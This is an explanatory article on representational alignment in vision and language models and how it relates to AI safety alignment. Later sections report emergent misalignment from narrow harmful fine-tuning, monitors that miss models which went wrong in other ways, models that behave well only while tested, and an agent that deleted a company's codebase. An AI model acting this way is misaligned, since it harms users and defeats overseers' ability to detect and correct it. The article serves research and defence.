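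The image classifiers behaved differently. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the classifiers' neighbours would not agree reliably without weight decay, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed. They also expected starting from small weights to work about as well as weight decay, but it worked less well. As they predicted, weight decay produced agreement on distances.

The other proof seemed to explain the Aristotelian pattern. It showed that two networks trained with different contrastive objectives can learn the same order of distances even when one network's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's. This happened in a simplified model, as the theory predicted. None of 96 pairs had the same full order with up to 268 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion.

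However, all 64 pairs of networks trained on 500,000 images differed even in which inputs were neighbours. If the theory had applied, an increasing curve would have accounted for all the mismatch in distances that a straight line left unexplained, but it typically accounted for only 15%. For pretrained vision and language models, such a curve explained about 0.1% of the mismatch or less. These models therefore order the distances differently, rather than each stretching a shared order in its own way.

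Another theory explains partial agreement by the structure of the data. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial languages that shared abstract rules but had different words and low-level rules. Small Transformers trained separately on two such languages had similar neighbourhoods, especially in their middle layers. The neighbourhoods were more similar when the languages shared more rules, but they never matched perfectly, because each network also needs details of its own language to predict the next word. If images and captions similarly share only abstract structure, agreement on broad categories could persist without further convergence on details. The experiments did not test this on images.

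### What remains in dispute

There is strong evidence that vision and language models match on coarse similarities far more than chance would predict. However, they share less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 15 million. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Given the low neighbour overlap, "overwhelming" is too strong if convergence means approaching a single representation. Researchers still disagree about whether the coarse match keeps growing in the newest models, whether global geometry is converging too, and whether better captions or different training would make the finer details match.

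*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on correlation cannot settle what a representation is about, even if models agree completely. Suppose two networks respond in the same way to dogs and to foxes seen at dusk. Their state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent anything that looks like a dog. The correlations fit both accounts, so the paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

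The comparisons of vision and language models in this dispute measure geometric similarity. Functional alignment requires separate evidence, and Huh and colleagues cite some, including a study in which a single linear map let a language model caption images from a vision model's representations. As with any stitch, the vision model may not use that information itself. Similar neighbourhoods are not enough to establish functional alignment. Doshi and colleagues found that two languages could have similar neighbourhoods inside one network but use different directions for the same information, so that a readout trained on one language failed on the other. The directions matched only when the training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Neighbour overlap, CKA and tree overlap ignore rotation, so they cannot detect this difference, nor do they show what would happen if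 researchers swapped parts of the models' internal states.

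## How does this differ from alignment in AI safety?

In AI safety, "alignment" is about whether a model does what people want. Even if vision and language models did converge on one representation, this would not show that any of them is aligned in that sense. Some papers use the word in both senses, which makes it easy to take evidence of one as evidence of the other.

### What safety researchers mean by alignment

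Safety researchers define alignment in several ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that these definitions are not all compatible. A common definition is the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Because scientists still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, much research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

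The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI as misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the case, the relevant intentions and values may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

Intent alignment is a narrower idea. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. It doesn't have to succeed, so an assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is still intent aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another definition, task reliability, under which an AI is aligned if it does what we want. The assistant would fail that definition. Under task reliability, making a system more capable also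 makes it more aligned.

Value alignment concerns what a system values, while intent alignment concerns whose wishes it tries to carry out. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe value alignment as the goal of building a model aligned with human values, often in the hope that it will benefit humanity broadly. An agent can be intent aligned with someone without sharing their values, as when an accountant does what an employer wants for the sake of a salary. A system that was intent aligned with a fraudster would help with the fraud, whereas one that shared most people's values would refuse.

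### Four differences

Representational alignment concerns how the internal states of two systems compare on the same inputs, whereas alignment in AI safety concerns whether what a system does, or tries to do, matches what people want. When one of the systems in a representational study is a person, the study shows how that person arranges a set of objects, not what the person wants done with them.

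A CKA of 0.9 between two networks describes their similarity and is neither good nor bad in itself. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that engineers who combine the predictions of several networks often prefer networks with very different representations, so they welcome a low score. In AI safety, a system is supposed to be aligned, and misalignment is a fault. Whether a system is trying to do what a particular person wants is still a factual question, though a hard one. The normative question is whose wishes or values it should follow.

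The two senses also differ in symmetry. Measures of representational alignment can be symmetric, like CKA, or directional, like stitching. Alignment in the safety sense is directional, because the system has to fit the people. If a system changed its users' preferences until they matched its own conduct, hardly anyone would call that a success. This possibility makes the target hard to define. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have not settled how to define a user's true goals when preferences are malleable or incomplete.

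Finally, a study that measures representational alignment succeeds if its score is accurate, whether high or low, and one that tries to increase alignment succeeds if the score rises on new data. Safety requires more than a good score over a set of inputs, because one action can do lasting harm. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Good behaviour in tests is not enough either, because a system can learn a goal that fits its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, as a training failure.

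### Why neither implies the other

Two chess opponents can see the same threat, though one wants to carry it out and the other to prevent it. Opponents can have conflicting goals even when their representations are identical. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, both copies produce the same activations at every layer for any given input, yet each plays to beat the other.

A program can have the same internal representations as one that helps its user and still work against that user. Suppose a program scores each possible move by how much it improves the player's chances, then recommends the highest-scoring move. A programmer makes a sign error in the last step, and the program now recommends the lowest-scoring move. The layers before that step are unchanged, so any similarity measure would rate them as identical in the two versions, even though the first version helps the player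 win and the second helps them lose.

The table adds another program, which scores moves using patterns that no player would recognise.

| | Recommends strong moves, as the player wants | Recommends losing moves |
|---|---|---|
| Represents positions much as the player does | A program that groups positions by the threats and plans the player sees, and picks the highest score | The same program with the sign error |
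| Represents positions in an unfamiliar way | A program that uses patterns no player would recognise, and picks the highest score | That program with the same sign error |

People tend to overlook the lower left cell, which Sucholutsky and colleagues compare to sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort take different steps to produce the same sorted list, so someone who only wants the list has no reason to prefer the algorithm that works more like a person would. Braun and colleagues' digit classifier with elephant-shaped activations is a real example.

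This independence is limited, because a system can't act on a distinction it doesn't represent. For example, D cannot separate squares from circles, whatever its user wants. To act as intended, a system must therefore represent some of the right information, though it can arrange that information differently from the way a person would.

### Human-like vision from eight classes

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner trained networks to sort photographs into very few classes. "Human-aligned" in the title means similar to human brain responses and similarity judgments. The study is about vision, not safety, but it is relevant to how much we can learn about what a system is for from how human-like its representations are.

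They made the classes from the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP. They found the direction along which its representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most and split the photographs at the median, which gave two classes. Splitting along the next direction as well gave four, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels. With eight classes, a label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The main comparisons varied only the labels, with the same network design, photographs and training procedure.

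Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and a map of 1,854 kinds of object based on 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They chose each network's best layer on one set of pictures or objects and scored it on another. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes scored at least as well as the 1,000-class network.

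The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network and every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. For 82% of the objects, it was closer to human judgments than the 1,000-class network was. Even networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of it.

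The eight-class objective was more complex than it sounds. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the number of classes limits the information in each label but not the knowledge used to draw the boundaries, which came from CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. They therefore also tried eight handmade classes, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these matched the 1,000-class networks on brain scans and beat them on human judgments, but did slightly worse than networks trained on the CLIP-derived classes. The advantage on brain scans also depended on the measure. With regression instead of RSA, networks trained on eight classes only approached the 1,000-class level, and those trained on 32 matched it.

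These networks were trained only to put each photograph in the right group, and none learned from human similarity judgments. People use vision for many purposes, such as finding food, recognising friends and avoiding traffic. If sorting photographs into eight groups can produce the most human-like representation in the comparison, then a human-like representation is weak evidence of human-like aims. It would be strong evidence only if systems with other aims rarely developed one.

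Similarity still provides some information about training. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. A high score can therefore count against some objectives without identifying the right one. The study also provides little evidence about the aims of an AI agent, because an image classifier has a training objective but does not pursue anything. It does undermine the inference from "this model sees as we do" to "this model was built to do what we do", since the eight-class network arranges objects in a human way but can't name them.

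### A third usage

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, use "representational alignment" in another sense, for one of two groups of AI alignment methods. Behavioural methods treat a model as a black box and work with its inputs and outputs, as when developers train a chatbot to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Representational methods examine or change a model's internals. For example, a researcher may train a probe to detect a concept in the model's activations, or add a "steering vector" to the activations to push the output towards a desired behaviour.

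Reis and La Cava ask whether a model's internals match human expectations and preferences. In their example, a model's activations should be more alike for "bicycle" and "unicycle" than for "bicycle" and "giraffe". This compares the model with what people already know about these things, so it requires neither a second network nor brain recordings.

The usages overlap in this example. A researcher could ask people to rate how similar the three things are and correlate their ratings with the distances in the model, which would be ordinary RSA. In other cases the usages differ. Reis and La Cava count steering a model away from dishonest answers as representational alignment, although it doesn't measure agreement between two systems. Stitching two image classifiers together measures such agreement without involving anyone's preferences.

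"Behavioural alignment" has the same ambiguity. Sucholutsky and colleagues use it for agreement between the outputs of two systems, such as a network and a person who misidentify the same pictures. Reis and La Cava use it for getting a model's outputs to match what people expect and prefer. A vision model that reproduced every human mistake would be perfectly aligned in the first sense, but not in the second if it were used by a hospital that wanted correct diagnoses.

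Reis and La Cava want researchers to combine the two kinds of method, partly because a model may behave well only while it is being trained or tested. They also warn that representational methods may measure how well a model matches concepts that have little or no bearing on its task performance.

### How the senses might connect

Sucholutsky and colleagues state that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. But they see a practical connection, because a system's initial representations constrain what it learns to output, and what it learns to output shapes its representations. Comparing representations might therefore help researchers find out why two systems behave differently, and changing representations might complement more direct ways of changing behaviour.

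Sucholutsky and colleagues also ask whether representational alignment could help with value alignment, which researchers mostly pursue by judging and training outputs. Outputs in a limited test can't show whether a model will stay aligned or only appears to be. They cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found directions in language models' activations related to honesty and manipulated them to make honest behaviour more likely. Sucholutsky and colleagues take this as a hint that giving models a more human-like representational structure could also help, at least as preparation for more targeted changes.

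That is a large step, because changing a model's activations along an honesty direction is representational alignment in Reis and La Cava's sense, but its success doesn't depend on whether the model arranges concepts as people do. Better evidence would come from making models' representations more or less human-like and then testing how well the models learn human values.

Sucholutsky and colleagues name two risks of making models' internal representations more human-like. People may find it harder to tell whether a model or a person produced something, and developers may build in a bias by choosing, without noticing, which people the model imitates. The map of human judgments in Mehta and Bonner's study, for instance, pools the answers of about 12,000 people, so a model could match it closely without matching any one of them. Representations also differ between speakers of different languages.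 Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and kinship aligned well but words for common actions and natural kinds aligned much less. For common actions and natural kinds, a model can't be equally close to the speakers of every language.

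## Does aligning representations help make AI systems safer?

To do what people want, an AI system must first work out what that is, often by watching what they do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that a system that learns people's values from their behavior will misjudge those values if it ignores the concepts people use to understand their situation.

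### Inferring what Alice wants

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building and assumes she does too will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

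Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer goals from behaviour, makes this mistake because it assumes that people plan with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer Alice's rewards $R$ and her picture of the world $\tilde{T}$ together from her path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the unlocked building. Of the four combinations, only the one where she prefers the bakery and knows about the building would take her to the bakery. Her trip to the restaurant rules that one out, so the probability that she prefers the bakery falls from one half to one third. If she later picks the bakery when both places are clearly within reach, the observer can be sure of her preference.

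Rane and colleagues simulated such choices in three mazes. In the hard case, the walker didn't notice the shortcuts and could reach the preferred goal in only one maze. The joint method identified the preference, while the standard method inferred the wrong one with high confidence. The two methods did about equally well in the other cases. When 100 people judged the same paths, 70% got the hard case right and at least 98% got each of the others.

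The study shows that an observer needs an accurate account of Alice's concepts, which is different from sharing them. An observer who also believed that every building was locked would avoid the mistake about her preference, but couldn't tell her about the way through. The experiment had only one concept that a walker could lack, and the researchers programmed it in by hand. They didn't compare activations, so the result doesn't fall under the geometric, functional or causal definition of alignment. It supports the claim that misjudging people's concepts can lead a system to misjudge their values, but doesn't establish whether the system would then act on those values.

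### Learning moral judgments from feedback

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether human-like representations help an agent learn values from feedback. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and asking a police officer for directions. One group of people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were.

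Each agent received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models, and learned only how to predict rewards from it. The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose from ten actions, drawn from a set of 25, and received a reward close to the chosen action's average moral rating. After these steps, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning any further. Wynn and colleagues counted a choice as harmful if its rating was below 50.

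Alignment was measured geometrically, by comparing each agent's table with the human one using RSA with Spearman's correlation. The results table shows how alignment correlated with the agents' choices.

| Outcome | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average moral rating | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Number of harmful choices | 0.14 | −0.69 |

Agents with more human-like tables made better choices and fewer harmful ones on new actions, but they made slightly more harmful choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that the harmful choices during learning were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same agents made far fewer severely harmful choices. In their tests of nine other values, the number of bad choices during learning also rose with alignment for compassion, integrity and loyalty.

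With the human table, an agent made about 38 harmful choices while learning and 18 on new actions. With a table based only on the length of each description, it made 594 and 438. Description length is a very weak baseline, so this doesn't show that human similarities are the best possible ones. A further test gives better evidence. Wynn and colleagues moved each language model's table gradually towards the human one, and the agents improved. The correlations come from only 20 tables, however many times the experimenters ran each agent.

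The agents were rewarded for matching human judgments, so the study is about learning values and not about adopting them. The prediction formula in the paper's theory makes the difference clear. If $y$ holds the ratings of the actions already tried, measured from a neutral point of zero, the predictions for new actions are

$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among the tried actions and $K_*$ those between tried and new ones. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses every prediction. A table that helps an agent learn to avoid cruelty would therefore help it just as much to learn to be cruel, if somebody rewarded cruelty.

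Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models choose actions directly. Alignment correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with harmful choices, because most of the models averaged fewer than one harmful choice. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the stronger claim that representational alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment. The chat model results count against this. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated at just 0.40 with people's, the highest of the 20 models, yet chat models like it rarely chose a harmful action. Human-like similarities helped the simple agents, but a system can evidently learn to make acceptable choices without closely matching human similarity ratings.

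### When more alignment makes learning worse

More alignment isn't always better, even for ordinary learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relation between alignment and performance on few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples).

Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new animal to a student by saying, for example, that it is more like a tiger than a horse. If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each message carries at most

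$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With full agreement, that is one bit. With 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many messages, and with 50% disagreement the messages are useless. With 90% disagreement it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most messages are backwards can reverse them.

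Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most aligned models were the best few-shot learners, and the least aligned ones did better than those in the middle. Accuracy on unusual images followed the same pattern. The table shows this for groups of five models chosen by their Pearson correlation with human judgments.

| Test images | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
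|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The results fit the theory only loosely. In the theory, learning is worst when student and teacher agree on half of all comparisons, but the experiment used the average alignment of the available models as the midpoint. The models' designs may also explain part of the pattern, since every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and good few-shot learning. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per class, and the relation was weaker on pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits.

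This is again geometric alignment, and it supports a safety claim about reliability. Vision models that closely match human similarity judgments tend to perform better on unfamiliar images. The evidence also suggests that making a very unhuman model only somewhat more human-like could make it less reliable.

### A mismatch that distorts judgment

People can easily tell that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that several language models have trouble judging grammar separately from morality. They used 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at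 −3.77.

Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap inside the models. They defined a model's moral direction as the difference between its average activations for good and bad actions, and defined directions for grammar and price in the same way. Sentences' positions along the moral direction correlated with their positions along the other two. To test whether this overlap affected behaviour, they reversed the activations along the moral direction while the model rated sentences. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

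The study compares the model with people geometrically and runs a causal test inside the model. It supports the claim that a difference in how models represent value can distort their judgments. It doesn't provide a remedy, because the same intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

### Comparing toxic and non-toxic models

Comparing models might also help developers recognise a dangerous one. In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on either toxic or non-toxic text, with three random seeds for each. Grant then used Model Alignment Search to swap internal states between the models through learned rotations. The score was the share of later tokens on which the receiving model matched the source model's text.

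Toxic models scored higher with one another than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models did not score significantly higher with one another than with toxic ones. A suspect model's high score with a known toxic model could therefore be a warning, but one could infer little from its low score with a known non-toxic model.

This is causal alignment, and Grant presents it as a proof of principle for diagnosing misaligned models. The evidence for that use is still weak. The toxic models started from the same network and were trained on the same data, so a model that became toxic in some other way might not match them. The pattern could also arise if toxic text is easier to predict. And these models produced toxic text openly, so reading their output would have been enough to identify them. The method would be most valuable for models whose toxic tendencies don't show in their output, but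 the experiment didn't include any.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, may start to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If emergent misalignment always changed activations in the same direction, developers could check any model for that direction or remove it.

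Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on more varied data. They also rewrote some datasets as programming tasks while keeping the content.

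| Model | Harmful datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

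The directions matched when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation, but mostly didn't when one looked like code. Li and colleagues confirmed this by removing the medical model's direction from both models. The medical model then misbehaved less, but the insecure-code model misbehaved more.

Soligo and colleagues' comparison is geometric and needs no rotation because fine-tuned copies of a model share coordinates. Together with Li and colleagues' causal test, it supports only the limited safety claim that one direction may work for models trained on similar kinds of data. A monitor that checks for a single "misalignment direction" could miss a model that went wrong in another way.

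Different fine-tuned models may share some of the components involved in emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found three attention heads, in the same positions in each model, whose activations in one model could partly replace those in another. This supports partial causal alignment, but the test used fixed responses rather than text the models wrote freely, so it doesn't show that a fix for one model would work in another.

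### Carrying a safety fix to another model

Moving a safety intervention between models that don't share coordinates requires a translation. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to do this from a small language model to a larger one in the same family:

1. Run both models on the same harmless inputs and record their activations at a chosen layer.
2. Keep the directions along which each model's activations vary most.
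3. Fit a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's, $A_R(x) \approx W A_S(x) + b$.
4. Use the map to carry over a direction that changes the small model's behaviour, and apply it in the large one.

The constant $b$ drops out in the last step because a direction is a difference between two states. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators. It compares a rotation, a linear map and a small neural network as translations, and sets the strength of the intervention separately from its direction.

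Researchers can fit a map between two models' representations using harmless inputs, without needing unsafe examples from the second model. But this tests only whether the models represent harmless inputs in compatible ways. The claim that a safety fix found in one model works in another requires causal alignment, so researchers have to apply the translated direction in the second model and check its behaviour.

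An alignment can fit harmless inputs well and still leave out the direction that matters. Suppose a researcher wants to transfer network A's shape direction, but all the harmless inputs are squares. A's second unit never varies, so the procedure drops it and maps the shape direction to zero. Real models could have the same problem, for example if harmless prompts hardly vary along the direction that controls refusals. Li and colleagues' results show another difficulty, since a direction from one model made another model worse even though the two shared coordinates.

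### Predicting the side effects of training

Representations may be more useful for predicting what training will do. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used the model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

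Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked a similar question about desirable values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and trained four open models on one value at a time. They then tested each trained model in situations where two values conflicted. They measured the effect of training as the fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that it closed. If training on fairness raised a model's honesty score from 0.60 to 0.70, the effect was 0.25.

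To predict these effects, they represented each value as the difference between a model's average activations on responses that supported the value and its average activations on responses that opposed it, then computed the cosine between every two values. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so two values can have similar descriptions and still affect training quite differently. A symmetric measure such as the cosine could have reached at most 0.89, because training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

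The tables of similarities between values also agreed across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This comparison is RSA with values in place of pictures, so it is evidence of geometric alignment between models. However, the models came from only two families, Olmo and Qwen, and the result does not show whether people would arrange the values in the same way.

The main result compares values within one model, so it doesn't depend on agreement between two systems. It supports the claim that developers can partly predict side effects before training, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves many unpredicted.

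Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then checked whether it kept to those values after they inserted a message that went against them. Models resisted better when the values in their set had more similar representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict resistance. Measuring representational similarity could therefore help developers choose values that a model will hold to under pressure. However, all the values came from Anthropic's constitution, so the experiment doesn't show whether a consistent set of harmful values would be just as hard to dislodge.
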